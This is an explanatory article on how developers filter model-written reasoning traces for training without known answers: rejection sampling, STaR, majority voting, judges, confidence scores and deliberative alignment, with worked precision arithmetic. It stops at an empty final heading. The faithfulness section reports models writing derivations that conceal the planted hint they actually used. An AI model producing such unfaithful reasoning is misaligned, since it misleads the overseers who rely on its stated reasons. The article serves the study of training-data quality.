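# Selecting model-written rationales for training without the correct answers: quality filters and what they miss

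## How rationales are sampled and filtered when the answer is unknown

A rationale, often called a chain of thought or a reasoning trace, is the reasoning a language model writes out on the way to an answer. Developers train models on rationales to make the models better at mathematics, science, programming and other work that takes several steps. They often use a language model to write the rationales, because having people write them is slow and expensive. Some of these rationales are wrong, so developers filter them before training. If developers have the ground truth (a known correct answer or a test for correctness), they can discard every rationale that leads to a wrong answer. Otherwise, they rely on indirect signs of quality, such as whether the text is complete, whether a second model rates it highly, or whether repeated attempts reach the same answer.

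*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) attributes the value of written steps to how language models compute. A model does a limited amount of work for each token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. A hard problem may need more than that, and written steps let the model record a partial result and continue from it.

An invented question shows what can go wrong. A straight fence runs for one furlong. It has a post at each end and a post every 20 yards in between. How many posts does it have? Suppose a model attempts this ten times. Two attempts are sound, six make the same mistake, and the other two fail in their own ways:

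- Sound: "A furlong is 220 yards. 220 ÷ 20 = 11 gaps. A row with a post at both ends has one more post than gaps, so there are 12 posts."
- Cut off: "A furlong is 220 yards. 220 ÷ 20 = 11 gaps. To get from gaps to posts, we"
- False length: "A furlong is 240 yards. 240 ÷ 20 = 12 gaps. A row with a post at both ends has one more post than gaps, so there are 13 posts."
- Miscounted, like five others: "A furlong is 220 yards. Each 20 yards needs one post. 220 ÷ 20 = 11, so there are 11 posts."

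### Rejection sampling and STaR

The standard way to turn model-written rationales into training data is rejection sampling. A developer gives a question to a model, the generator, and samples N candidate rationales. The candidates differ because the software picks each token at random, according to probabilities the model assigns. A filter accepts or rejects each candidate. The developer then fine-tunes a model, the student, on the accepted rationales, adjusting its parameters to make that text more probable. The generator and student may be the same model. Ordinary fine-tuning treats every accepted rationale as text to imitate, so a false step that passes the filter influences the student as much as a true one.

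*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that the name "rejection sampling" comes from statistics. A statistician who cannot draw directly from a complicated distribution draws from a simpler one and discards the draws that fail a check. Here the current model supplies the draws, and the developer wants the distribution of good responses. The check can also be a score, in which case the developer must decide how to use it to select candidates. In Lambert's example, there are five prompts with four candidates each. Taking the best candidate per prompt gives every prompt one training example, however poor its candidates are. Taking the five best candidates overall gives one prompt two examples and another none. Best-of-N sampling also draws and scores candidates, but it returns the top one to the user and leaves the model unchanged.

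*LightReasoner* (2025) describes the common practice for reasoning tasks as generating several traces and keeping only those whose final answers match the ground truth. An early and influential version is *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner), by Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022). They started with GPT-J (six billion parameters), a set of questions with known answers, and about ten worked examples with rationales. The model wrote a rationale and an answer for each question, and if the answer was right, the rationale went into the training set. The researchers fine-tuned the original model on that set, had the improved model attempt the questions again, and repeated the cycle until accuracy stopped rising.

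Questions that the model never solves contribute no rationales to this loop, so for each failure Zelikman and colleagues showed the model the correct answer as a hint and had it write a rationale leading to that answer. If the second attempt reached the answer, they added it to the training set without the hint, as though the model had solved the question alone. The first attempts are answer-blind generation, and the hinted ones are answer-conditioned generation. Hints bring hard questions into the training set but may teach the model to argue towards a conclusion it already has.

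On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option multiple-choice questions about everyday life, GPT-J scored 36.6% with only worked examples in its prompt. Fine-tuning on answers alone raised the score to 60.0%, the STaR loop without hints to 68.8%, and the loop with hints to 72.5%. Training on filtered rationales helped, even though the filter did not check the reasoning.

That last point is also the method's weakness. *STaR* assumes that rationales leading to correct answers are better than those leading to wrong ones, which may be true on average but still fail in many individual cases. A random guess on a five-option question is right a fifth of the time. An appendix to the paper collects rationales that reached the right answer through bad reasoning. In one, the question is what a small dog is likely to be barking up after a squirrel runs home, and the model answers "a tree" on the grounds that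 squirrels are not small dogs. A rationale for the fence question could likewise take a furlong to be 240 yards, allot one post to every 20 yards, and reach the correct answer of 12 because the two errors cancel.

### With and without the ground truth

STaR always filters rationales using the correct answer, even when the generator has not seen it, and many later pipelines do the same. *OCC-RAG* (2026), which describes a model for answering questions from documents, first drops rationales with a missing section and then compares the final answer with the correct one. If the two do not match exactly, a judge (a language model that scores or accepts another model's output) rechecks the answer. This judge's task is easy because it is given the correct answer and only has to decide whether the two answers are equivalent.

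Without the ground truth, the generator and the filter have no correct answer to compare with, so a judge must work out whether "12 posts" is right. Zelikman and colleagues also tried training without ground truth. They replaced the known answer with a majority vote, the most frequent answer among several samples, so the loop needed only questions. They report that this version "significantly underperformed" the one with ground truth. An answer that a model supplies in place of the ground truth is called a pseudo-label.

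Sometimes developers lack correct answers because nobody has them. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) argues that reliable answers become harder to obtain as models reach or pass human expertise in specialised fields. More often, somebody could produce the answers, but doing so is expensive. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) points to the cost of standard answers for mathematics problems and of test cases for code.

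For open-ended questions, even a recorded outcome may not determine which rationale is right. *Recon* (2026), for example, deals with user modelling, which means predicting what a particular person will do. If someone bought a certain book, many rationales fit that purchase, and a rationale can fit without explaining why the person did not buy a plausible alternative.

The question can also be faulty, particularly when a model wrote it. If the fence question didn't say whether there are posts at the ends, 10, 11 and 12 would all be defensible. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) warns that a flawed or ambiguous question can still receive a confident answer. Its remedy is to reword each question and reject those whose answer changes with the wording.

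### Five properties of a rationale

The same term for rationale quality can mean different things in different papers. Five properties need separating, because a filter that tests one may give no information about the others.

A rationale is complete when it includes every step needed for the conclusion and ends with an answer. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (Li, Ganti and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines completeness as explaining all the necessary steps and evidence. A simple program can detect a missing answer, but a missing step is harder to detect. In one of the STaR examples, the model restated that the answer must be a place to gain knowledge other than school or text, then named "meeting" without giving any argument for it.

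Coherence means that the steps do not contradict one another and that each appears to follow from the ones before it, whether or not it does. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) uses a narrower definition, under which a step is incoherent if it relies on something the text has not introduced, such as adding 42 when no earlier step produced a 42. The paper treats validity, which requires that the step itself contain no error, as a separate criterion. The miscounted fence rationale meets both definitions of coherence, but its rule of one post per 20 yards is wrong for a fence with posts at both ends.

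A rationale is grounded if the question, the supplied evidence or established knowledge supports its factual claims. The rationale with the false length fails on grounding alone, because 13 posts would be right if a furlong were 240 yards.

A rationale can reach the correct answer through invalid steps. Lee and Hockenmaier cite ProcessBench, a test set with step-by-step error labels, in which the share of correct answers with invalid reasoning reached 51.8% on the olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH. A filter that checks only final answers would pass those cases.

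Finally, a rationale is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. (Some authors use the word for agreement with the source or with earlier steps, which is closer to grounding and validity.) In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a right triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm. If the prompt contains a false hint that the sides add up to 32, a model may write out the usual derivation, copy 32 into the last line and never mention the hint. The written steps are then not the reason for the answer. In experiments they review, researchers planted an answer in the prompt, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Barez and colleagues add that such tests can overstate the problem, though they still regard any notable degree of unfaithfulness as dangerous.

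Faithfulness and soundness vary independently. A rationale is faithful but unsound if the model really did allot one post to every 20 yards and got the wrong answer. If the model instead remembered "12" from a similar puzzle and filled in the steps afterwards, the rationale can be sound but is unfaithful. Nwadike and colleagues suggest testing faithfulness by changing a step that ought to matter and checking whether the answer changes. This requires running the generator again, so filters that only read the finished text cannot do it.

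### Filters that need no answer

Five kinds of filter can be used without the correct answer. The table shows their likely results for each fence rationale, with the known answer for comparison.

| Filter | Sound (12) | Cut off (no answer) | False length (13) | Miscounted (11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known answer | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| Format rules | passes | fails | passes | passes |
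| Text-quality judge | passes | probably fails | passes unless the judge knows the length of a furlong | passes unless the judge recounts |
| Agreement between samples | fails | fails | fails | passes |
| Model confidence | probably fails | may pass | probably fails | probably passes |
| Support from a source | passes | passes | fails | passes |

Format rules reject malformed text on the assumption that its reasoning is also flawed. They take little compute and are usually applied first. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a family of language models, reports mechanically removing samples in which the reasoning and the final answer were not properly separated. In the fence example, a rule of this kind catches only the cut-off rationale and accepts the other seven of the eight flawed candidates, a false accept rate of 88%.

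Using judges to filter rationales assumes that recognising a bad rationale is easier than writing a good one. *UQ* (2025), which introduces a benchmark of questions with no known answer, offers some support for this. It tested models on 500 hard questions with known answers and found that the ability to validate answers grew faster with model capability than the ability to produce them. This result favours strong judges, but it does not establish that any particular judge is accurate enough to select training data.

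What a filter keeps also depends on the criteria the judge scores. *FineInstructions* (2026) used a small judge model with a five-point scale and kept everything that scored four or more. The lowest score is for an irrelevant response, and the highest is for one that addresses the query without vague, repetitive or extraneous content. Taken literally, the scale would give the false-length rationale full marks, although the paper reports that in practice the judge also removed answers that the source document didn't support. Li and colleagues found that correctness and completeness were among the best predictors of which response people preferred, but so was plausibility, which they define as sounding right "regardless of truth". A judge that imitates such preferences could learn to reward rationales that sound right but are false. Nwadike and colleagues accept judging against a rubric where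 no mechanical check exists, but advise treating it as weaker evidence.

Agreement filters assume that correct reasoning tends to converge on one answer while mistakes lead to different ones. The idea goes back to *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), which sampled several rationales and took the most common answer. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) used this vote to filter training data. For each question, their filter finds the most common answer among the samples and keeps every rationale that ends in it.

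In the fence example, the six miscounted rationales win the vote and the two sound ones are discarded, so precision (the share of kept rationales that are sound) is zero. Without a filter, it would have been 20%. The example is contrived to produce this result, but the pattern occurs in real models. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) finds that self-consistent errors, where a model repeats the same incorrect response across random samples, stay as frequent or become more frequent as models grow. Voting also ignores the steps in a rationale, so it keeps a nonsensical one that happens to end in the winning answer. It also needs answers that software can extract and compare. He et al. note that mathematics suits it well, but that many general tasks offer no usable criterion for a vote.

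The pipeline in *On-Policy Self-Training* discards questions on which every sample matches the candidate answer, on the grounds that the student has little left to learn from them.

A model's confidence can serve as a filter if it tends to be higher when the model is right. One common measure is the average log-probability of the tokens in a response, (1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where x is the question, yₜ is the token at position t and T is the length. He et al. list several variants, including one that measures how far the model's predictions are from a uniform spread over its vocabulary. They study these measures as rewards in reinforcement learning, where training makes high-scoring responses more probable, but filtering with them also assumes that confidence tracks correctness. Because the generator miscounts six times in ten, it presumably gives "11 posts" more probability than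 "12 posts". The cut-off rationale may also score well, since the average covers only the tokens present and has no penalty for a missing ending.

Another limitation of agreement and confidence is that the signal comes entirely from the model's own outputs, which is why *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) classes such methods as self-referential. A rationale accepted this way has been confirmed only by the model that wrote it, and the same is true when that model acts as judge.

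Checking rationales against source documents brings in information from outside the generator. It assumes that the source is right and that the errors worth catching are false statements of fact. Lee and Hockenmaier describe one way to do this, in which a model reads two passages together and decides whether the first supports the second. Given a table of old English measures, such a filter would reject the 240-yard furlong, which format rules and voters on other questions might let through. It would accept the cut-off rationale, because every statement in it is true. It would also accept the miscounted one, whose facts agree with the table but are used incorrectly.

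Lee and Liang (2026) combined these families in *Self-Verified Distillation*, using no ground truth, outside teacher or tools. They took questions from an existing collection and ignored its answers. They had a Qwen3 model write up to eight candidate solutions for each question, and dropped those with incomplete reasoning or no final answer. The same model then checked each remaining candidate in three ways. First, it inferred the question from the solution and judged whether this matched the original question. Next, it looked for errors of fact and logic. Finally, it judged whether the solution was correct. In the strictest version, the model repeated each check five times, and a candidate had to pass every time.

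With those settings, the four-billion-parameter model's score on the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 59.3% to 69.3%. Training on unfiltered output made it worse at programming. So a model's own checks can carry useful information, at least for this model and these subjects.

Requiring all fifteen verdicts to be favorable can discard many sound rationales. If each verdict had an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing a sound rationale, fewer than half of the sound ones would survive (0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46). Lee and Liang found that strict checking could leave too little training data unless they sampled enough candidates.

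How much repetition helps against a shared mistake depends on whether the verdicts are independent. If each of five correctness checks had an independent 30% chance of catching the miscounted posts, all five would approve the solution only 17% of the time (0.7⁵). But if the model overlooks the end post every time it reads that rationale, five checks are no better than one. The first check, which reconstructs the question from the solution, would not help either, because the miscounted solution describes the fence well enough to pass. Lee and Liang acknowledge that their filter may accept incorrect solutions, and that training on them can reinforce systematic mistakes or make a model more confident in flawed reasoning.

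## What published training recipes filter for

Developers rarely rely on signs of quality alone. Most well-documented recipes also compare the final answer with a reference, although in some of them a model supplied the reference. Recipes with no reference are most common where the model invents its own problems or where a written policy determines what counts as a good response.

### Completeness, length and repetition

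Kim, Joo and colleagues (2023), in *The COT COLLECTION*, published an early large set of filtered rationales. They took 1,060 language tasks with known answers and had Codex, an OpenAI model, write five rationales per question. The examples in the prompt put the answer before the rationale, so this was answer-conditioned generation. The researchers then dropped a rationale if it

- did not contain the correct answer,
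- came to more than 512 tokens together with the answer,
- duplicated an earlier rationale,
- repeated a sentence, or
- contained strings that usually mark the start of computer code, which Codex often added at the end.

One collection kept 1.84 million model-written rationales, each of which had to contain the reference answer. This is a weak test when the generator has already seen the answer. In one rationale that passed, the task is to remove repeated characters from a string. The model writes that there are none, so the string will stay the same, and then gives a shorter string, which is the reference answer. In another, the model describes option A and concludes that "D should be chosen". The collection still scored slightly higher than human-written rationales on an automated measure of coherence between steps (0.781 against 0.776).

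The generator in *OCC-RAG*, Qwen3.5-27B, tended to reason at length about simple questions, so the developers dropped every rationale with a reasoning section of more than 1,256 tokens. They also dropped any with more than ten "thinking markers", such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". These words can introduce a correction, so this second rule may remove some rationales in which the model catches its own mistake.

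The reference answers in *OCC-RAG* also come from models. For most of the data, a model wrote question-and-answer pairs from a Wikipedia paragraph, and a judge removed the inaccurate ones. The labels on the 43,000 unanswerable questions are less reliable. The developers removed some of the supporting text and had a question-answering model try again with the rest. If it failed to recover the original answer, they labelled the question unanswerable. The filter then drops any rationale that answers such a question. If the remaining text did contain the answer and the model missed it, the filter discards the sound rationales and keeps those that wrongly decline to answer.

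The reports on two widely used reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 (both 2025), list similar rules alongside a check of the final answer. DeepSeek removed rationales with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code because they were hard to read, and kept about 600,000 reasoning examples. The Qwen developers also removed responses with heavy repetition, obvious guessing, or a summary that disagreed with the reasoning.

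### Judges that score coherence

*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a Tencent model that reasons about images for robots. The developers first trained it with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. They then had it write four new candidate rationales per question and filtered those. They chose not to train on the rationales from the reinforcement learning stage, partly because these mixed correct and spurious reasoning.

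The developers kept a candidate only if its final answer scored above a threshold when compared with the reference. A judge then scored whether the reasoning was logically coherent, avoided repetition, and based its intermediate steps on the image. The developers also favoured questions on which the surviving candidates agreed, because agreement suggested that the model had not made a lucky guess. About one million examples remained.

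The first step therefore used ground truth. For multiple-choice questions, this also makes the agreement test nearly redundant, because candidates that all match the reference must agree with one another. The test adds information only if it counts how many of the original four passed. The developers don't report the judge's threshold or how many candidates it rejected, so readers can't tell how much of the filtering was due to coherence.

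### Stopping bad candidates early

Writing a full rationale and then discarding it wastes computation. Chowdhury, Zawad and Yan (2026), in *Know When To Fold 'Em*, check each candidate while the model is still writing it. The model writes both the problem and the solution, so there is no ground truth. Simple rules run at three points:

- Before the solution, they reject a problem that has no question mark, contains non-English script, or has fewer than 8 or more than 100 words.
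- Halfway through the solution, they look for arithmetic errors, phrases typical of hallucination, answer markers that are early or duplicated, and unexpected negative numbers. They also reject any number above 10 million or more than 100 times the largest number in the problem.
- At the end, they reject a solution with a cut-off ending, a missing answer marker, a mismatched final answer or leaked prompt text.

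A judge then scores the remaining candidates from one to five, and the researchers discard those below three. The early checks cut the number of tokens by 11% to 77% compared with writing every candidate in full, depending on the model and benchmark.

The paper's main example involves a program with 60 downloads in its first month, four times as many in the second, and 30% fewer than that in the third. The model multiplies 60 by three instead of four and reaches 366 instead of 468. The halfway check stops the solution after 254 tokens, compared with 875 for the full attempt. The arithmetic in 3 × 60 = 180 is correct, and the mistake is in reading the question. Apart from the limits on size, none of the listed halfway rules compares the numbers in the solution with the question, so it is unclear which rule would catch this mistake.

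Chowdhury and colleagues also measured how often the early rules go wrong. They had Llama-3.1-8B finish 1,000 solutions for each of seven benchmarks and labelled each solution good if it passed all the final checks. They then applied the early rules to the same text. On average, the rules would have rejected 3.2% of the good solutions and missed 8.7% of the bad ones. These figures measure only how well the early rules predict the final checks, so a wrong solution that passes both counts as a success.

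The paper also gives a proof that early stopping does not bias the quality of the retained data. Let q be 1 if a finished candidate would pass every final check and 0 otherwise, and let Mₜ be the expected value of q given the text written up to stage t. Mₜ changes as the text grows, but its expected change at each stage is zero, which makes it a martingale. The average of M at stopping therefore equals the average of q under full generation.

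That average covers the rejected candidates as well as the survivors. Chowdhury and colleagues interpret it as describing only the survivors, but their own figures contradict this. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, 74% of all solutions were good, but the reported error rates imply about 97% among those the early rules would let through. So the proof does not rule out a skewed selection. For example, the limit of 10 million removes every sound solution that involves a larger number.

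### Keeping rationales that help predict the next words

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *RATIONALYST*, keep a rationale if it makes the text after it easier to predict. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct read documents and insert short rationales that spell out unstated links between sentences. The same model then estimated the probability of the following text with and without each rationale. For a rationale r inserted before token xᵢ, the loss is

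L(r) = −Σ wⱼ₋ᵢ log p(xⱼ | r, x₁ … xⱼ₋₁),

where the sum runs from token i to the end of the text. The weight w shrinks by a factor of 0.9 with each token of distance, so about half of it falls on the next seven tokens. If L(∅) is the loss with no rationale, the filter keeps r when L(∅) − L(r) ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold that the researchers choose.

This measures how well a rationale fits the text, whether or not the text is right. Suppose a document contains the fence problem and concludes that there are 12 posts. A rationale saying that posts outnumber gaps by one should make "12" easier to predict. If the document concludes that there are 11, a rationale saying that each 20 yards needs one post should be more helpful for predicting "11".

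Jiang and colleagues took about 14,000 of their 79,000 rationales from worked answers in GSM8K and ECQA, a set of commonsense questions, so the text that these rationales had to help predict contained the correct answers. The other 65,000 came from the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text, where the text to be predicted is whatever the writer wrote, correct or not.

For the two question sets, Jiang and colleagues labelled 100 rationales by hand, half of them good and half bad, and set the threshold τ so that 95% of the accepted ones were good. This gave a τ of 1.2 for GSM8K and 0.5 for ECQA. On a balanced sample, 95% precision means that a good rationale is 19 times as likely to pass as a bad one, but precision also depends on the mix of candidates. If only a fifth of them were good, the same filter would have a precision of about 83% (0.2 × 19 ÷ (0.2 × 19 + 0.8)). The researchers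 later checked rationales that the trained model wrote for new questions and found their accuracy close to the target.

They labelled no data from the Pile and set τ to zero for it, so a rationale passed if it did not make the prediction worse. Only 6% passed overall, with rates from 2.6% for GitHub to 29.8% for Stack Exchange. The rest made the next words harder to predict. Some of those may have been false, but a true rationale can also hurt prediction by interrupting the text.

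The researchers trained a model on the accepted rationales and used it to choose between another model's possible next steps. Accuracy rose by 2.1 to 5.7 percentage points on seven benchmarks, and the gain was smaller on all seven when they left out the rationales from the Pile. Those unlabelled rationales were therefore useful, although nobody had measured how many of them were sound.

### Majority answers in OpenMathReasoning

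OpenMathReasoning, an NVIDIA dataset, uses a majority vote for most of its problems. Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues (2025), in *AIMO-2 Winning Solution*, collected 540,000 mathematics problems from the Art of Problem Solving forums. A model extracted a final answer from the forum discussion for 190,000 of them and found none for another 90,000. The remaining 260,000 were requests for proofs, which a model rewrote as questions with a final answer. These last two groups, 65% of the problems, had no reference answer.

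The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B wrote up to 32 solutions per problem, each limited to 16,384 tokens. If a problem had a reference answer, the researchers kept the solutions that reached it, using another model to judge whether answers were equivalent. Otherwise, they used the majority answer in place of the reference. They kept 3.2 million of 5.2 million solutions.

When the generators cannot solve a problem, checking against a reference answer rejects every candidate and drops the problem, but voting nearly always produces a winner, so the problem stays in the dataset with its most common wrong answer as the label. The rewritten proofs may be especially vulnerable, since a faulty rewrite can leave a question with no single right answer. Moshkov and colleagues report only a combined yield, so it is unclear whether voting was less strict than checking against reference answers.

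The pseudo-labels also affect later stages. The researchers trained a model to pick the best of several solutions, and kept a training example only if the generator had picked a correct solution. This cut the examples from one million to 565,000. For problems without a reference, "correct" presumably meant agreeing with the vote.

Some solutions in the same project ran Python code, and the researchers had a model label each block of code by whether it produced a new result and how important it was. They used these labels, along with checks on the final answer and the number of code blocks, to reduce 1.2 million solutions to 15,000. In the next round, with a different generator, filtering by the labels lowered performance, so the researchers dropped them and removed only solutions that were incorrect or used no code.

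### Deliberative alignment

Safety training often has no answer key, because whether a response is acceptable depends on how a policy applies to the request. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company taught its o-series models to reason about such policies. OpenAI began with a reasoning model trained to be helpful but without any safety data. It added the relevant rules to each safety-related prompt and had the model write a rationale and a response. A judge with access to the rules filtered the results. OpenAI then removed the rules from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the examples that passed, so that it would learn to recall and apply the rules unaided. The same judge then supplied rewards during reinforcement learning.

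Nobody labelled the rationales or responses by hand. Human judgement entered through the rules and the safety categories that determine which rules apply. In OpenAI's example, a user sends an encoded request for an untraceable way to pay for a pornographic website. The model decodes the message and notes that running such a site might be legal. It then refuses, concluding that the user is asking for help with wrongdoing because they want to avoid the police. A judge has to assess whether the model applied the policy fairly.

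*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI kept this filter when training GPT-5 but changed the rules. The earlier policy called for refusing any prompt that sought something close to advice on wrongdoing. The newer one permits general information that would not meaningfully help someone cause harm, such as a broad overview of common car-theft methods. The filter could therefore now accept an overview that it would have rejected under the earlier policy.

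Yuan and colleagues say the filter removes examples with unsafe answers. If that is the only criterion, a rationale that misstates the rules can pass as long as the response is safe. The rewards in GPT-5's reinforcement learning stage likewise depend only on the prompt and the final response. One model scores safety and another scores helpfulness, each from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product of the two scores.

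*On Deliberative Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, praises the method for the narrow goal of teaching a model known rules, but objects to a model judging its own outputs during training. If the starting model has a flaw, training could entrench and amplify it. People check the results only afterwards and can catch only the problems they recognise. This is a more serious problem for the filter if the generator and the judge misread the same rules. OpenAI describes them as separate components but doesn't report how often they make the same mistakes.

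Other researchers have adapted the approach. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) uses a stronger model's reasoning about policies to train a weaker one. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues build a set of just 1,000 policy-based examples and name "rigorous filtering" as one of its three principles.

### Reported yields and error rates

| Recipe | Share or number kept | Reference answer | Reported accuracy of the filter |
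|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 1.84 million | Yes, and the generator saw it | None |
| *OCC-RAG* | About 3.25 million | Yes, mostly model-written | None |
| *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* | About 1 million | Yes | None |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | Varies | No | Early rules reject 3.2% of good solutions and miss 8.7% of bad ones, as judged by the final checks |
| Jiang and colleagues | 19.5% (GSM8K), 57.6% (ECQA), 6% (the Pile) | Yes for GSM8K and ECQA, no for the Pile | 95% precision on hand-labelled examples, none for the Pile |
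| Moshkov and colleagues | 62% | For 35% of problems, with a vote for the rest | None |
| OpenAI | Not stated | No, a written policy instead | None |

These reports are good evidence of what developers do, but weak evidence that the filters work. A filter's yield shows how strict it was, but a strict filter can still keep the wrong rationales. The finished model's success doesn't show that the filter worked either. Moshkov and colleagues won their competition with 34 of 50 problems solved, but they also had strong generators, a large set of problems, and answers for a third of them. Isolating a filter's effect requires training runs that differ only in the filter, like those of the OpenThoughts project.

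Measuring a filter's accuracy directly can take much less work. Jiang and colleagues set their thresholds with 100 hand-labelled examples, but these were grade-school arithmetic and everyday questions. Experts would need far longer to label olympiad solutions of up to 16,384 tokens.

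## What theory says a filter can do without the answer

### Precision depends on the candidates

A filter's precision depends on its two accept rates and on the quality of the candidates. Let p be the share of candidates that are sound, a the share of sound rationales that the filter accepts, and f its false accept rate. The filter keeps a fraction pa of all candidates that is sound and a fraction (1 − p)f that is flawed, so its precision is

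pa / (pa + (1 − p)f).

The same formula is simpler as odds, meaning the ratio of sound to flawed rationales:

odds after filtering = p/(1 − p) × a/f.

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of sound rationales and 60% of flawed ones. Filtering with this judge multiplies the odds that a rationale is sound by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.58, whatever the starting pool. If 600 of 1,000 candidates are sound, the judge keeps 570 sound and 240 flawed ones, for a precision of 70%. If only 100 are sound, it keeps 95 sound and 540 flawed ones, for a precision of 15%. To reach 90% precision while still accepting 95% of sound rationales, the judge could accept only about 16% of flawed rationales in the first pool and about 1.2% in the second. Filtering is therefore hardest on problems where the generator is weakest, and often nobody has the answers to those problems.

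In the fence example, format rules accept every sound candidate and 88% of the flawed ones. This multiplies the odds that an accepted candidate is sound by only 1.14, raising precision from 20% to 22%.

The formula is exact when a and f are the averages for the pool being filtered. Mistakes arise when a developer measures them on one pool and applies them to another. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed the verdicts of eight judge models on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The judges' accept rates for right and wrong answers both varied with question difficulty. A forecast based on average rates predicted that using nine judge calls per candidate instead of one would raise the share of questions answered correctly by 10.0 percentage points. The real gain was 4.8 points, and a forecast that used each question's own rates predicted 4.6.

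The false accept rate also depends on which model wrote the candidates. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, Iyengar found that the standard tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B and 31% of those written by the much stronger GPT-4o. Yet in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found that among programs that passed such tests, those written by weaker models were more often wrong.

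The two findings are compatible because a strong model writes fewer wrong programs. Suppose 90% of the strong model's programs and 10% of the weak model's are right, and the tests accept every right program. With Iyengar's false accept rates, precision would be 97% for the strong model and 88% for the weak one.

### Drawing more candidates

Drawing more candidates for the same question increases the number of rationales kept, but not the fraction of them that are sound. If 10% of the candidates are sound, the judge above keeps 95 sound and 540 flawed rationales out of 1,000, and about 950 sound and 5,400 flawed out of 10,000.

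The same limit applies to a developer who wants only one rationale per question. Iyengar derives the chance of ending up with a correct one by drawing N candidates and choosing at random among those that pass:

P × (1 − (1 − k)ᴺ),

where P is the filter's precision on that question and k is the chance that any one candidate passes. The second factor is the chance that at least one candidate passes. It approaches 1 as N grows, so the whole expression approaches P and never exceeds it. In the pool that is 10% sound, the chance is 9.5% with one candidate, 14.7% with four and 15.0% with sixteen. The chance that at least one of the sixteen is sound is 81%, so a sound rationale is usually available, but the filter seldom leads the developer to it.

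Real models show a similar gap. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) drew 10,000 samples per problem and found many problems for which the correct answer rarely appeared. Iyengar reanalysed its samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 competition mathematics problems. The model produced at least one correct answer for 98% of the problems, but a majority vote chose the correct answer for only about 43%.

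Iyengar's formula assumes that the candidates for a question are independent and that the filter's accept rates on that question stay fixed. Under those conditions, the number of draws doesn't affect precision on a single question. More draws can still lower the precision of the whole dataset, because they bring in harder questions. With equal numbers of questions from the two pools above, precision is 46% if the developer draws one candidate for each question and keeps those that pass. It falls to 43% if the developer keeps drawing until every question has an accepted rationale, because the harder questions then make up half of the dataset.

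Stroebl and colleagues observed this effect on programming tasks. Models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and programs that passed only after many attempts were more often wrong. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), human experts rechecked mathematics solutions that an automatic verifier had accepted. When a problem needed two attempts to produce both an accepted and a rejected solution, the experts rejected 28% of the accepted solutions. They rejected 35% when it took three or four attempts and 49% when it took five to eight. Two judge models also rejected more solutions as the number of attempts rose, but they rejected far fewer than the experts did, only 24% and 13% in the last group.

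Stroebl and colleagues suspect that a weak generator with an imperfect filter can't produce good enough data to train a competitive reasoning model, but they did not test this by training one. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical study of AI systems that store their own discoveries, adds that if the false accept rate stays fixed, invalid items can enter the store faster than new genuine ones.

### Combining filters

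Requiring rationales to pass a second filter multiplies the odds again, but the relevant accept rates are those for rationales that passed the first. If both filters miss the same flaws, the second adds nothing.

In the fence example, applying the format rules and then checking against a table of measures raises precision only from 22% to 25%, because the six miscounted rationales pass both filters. Using a second set of format rules instead of the table would have left precision at 22%.

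Another way to combine filters is to ask a judge for several verdicts on the same rationale. The table shows the results for the judge that accepts 95% of sound rationales and 60% of flawed ones. Verdicts are independent if, within the sound rationales and within the flawed ones, the first verdict does not help predict the next.

| Rule for acceptance | Sound accepted | Flawed accepted | Precision, pool 60% sound | Precision, pool 10% sound |
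|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 95% | 60% | 70% | 15% |
| Both of two independent verdicts | 90% | 36% | 79% | 22% |
| All of five independent verdicts | 77% | 8% | 94% | 53% |
| Majority of five independent verdicts | 99.9% | 68% | 69% | 14% |
| All of five identical verdicts | 95% | 60% | 70% | 15% |

A majority rule, unlike a unanimity rule, makes this judge slightly worse. The judge accepts flawed rationales more often than it rejects them, so adding votes makes the majority more likely to accept them.

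Iyengar proves that, in general, taking the majority of several verdicts lowers the attainable precision if it raises the acceptance rate by a larger factor for wrong answers than for right ones. Iyengar then tested this with nine calls per answer, each to a judge picked at random from the eight. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the majority rule accepted 5% more wrong answers and 3% more right ones than a single call did. Attainable precision fell on 61% of the problems, although the average barely changed. On GPQA, the rule accepted 25% fewer wrong answers and 7% more right ones, and precision rose on 86% of the questions.

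The eight judges' mistakes on MATH-500 were correlated. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the judges. Using different judge models therefore doesn't guarantee that their errors differ.

### What a student learns from partly flawed data

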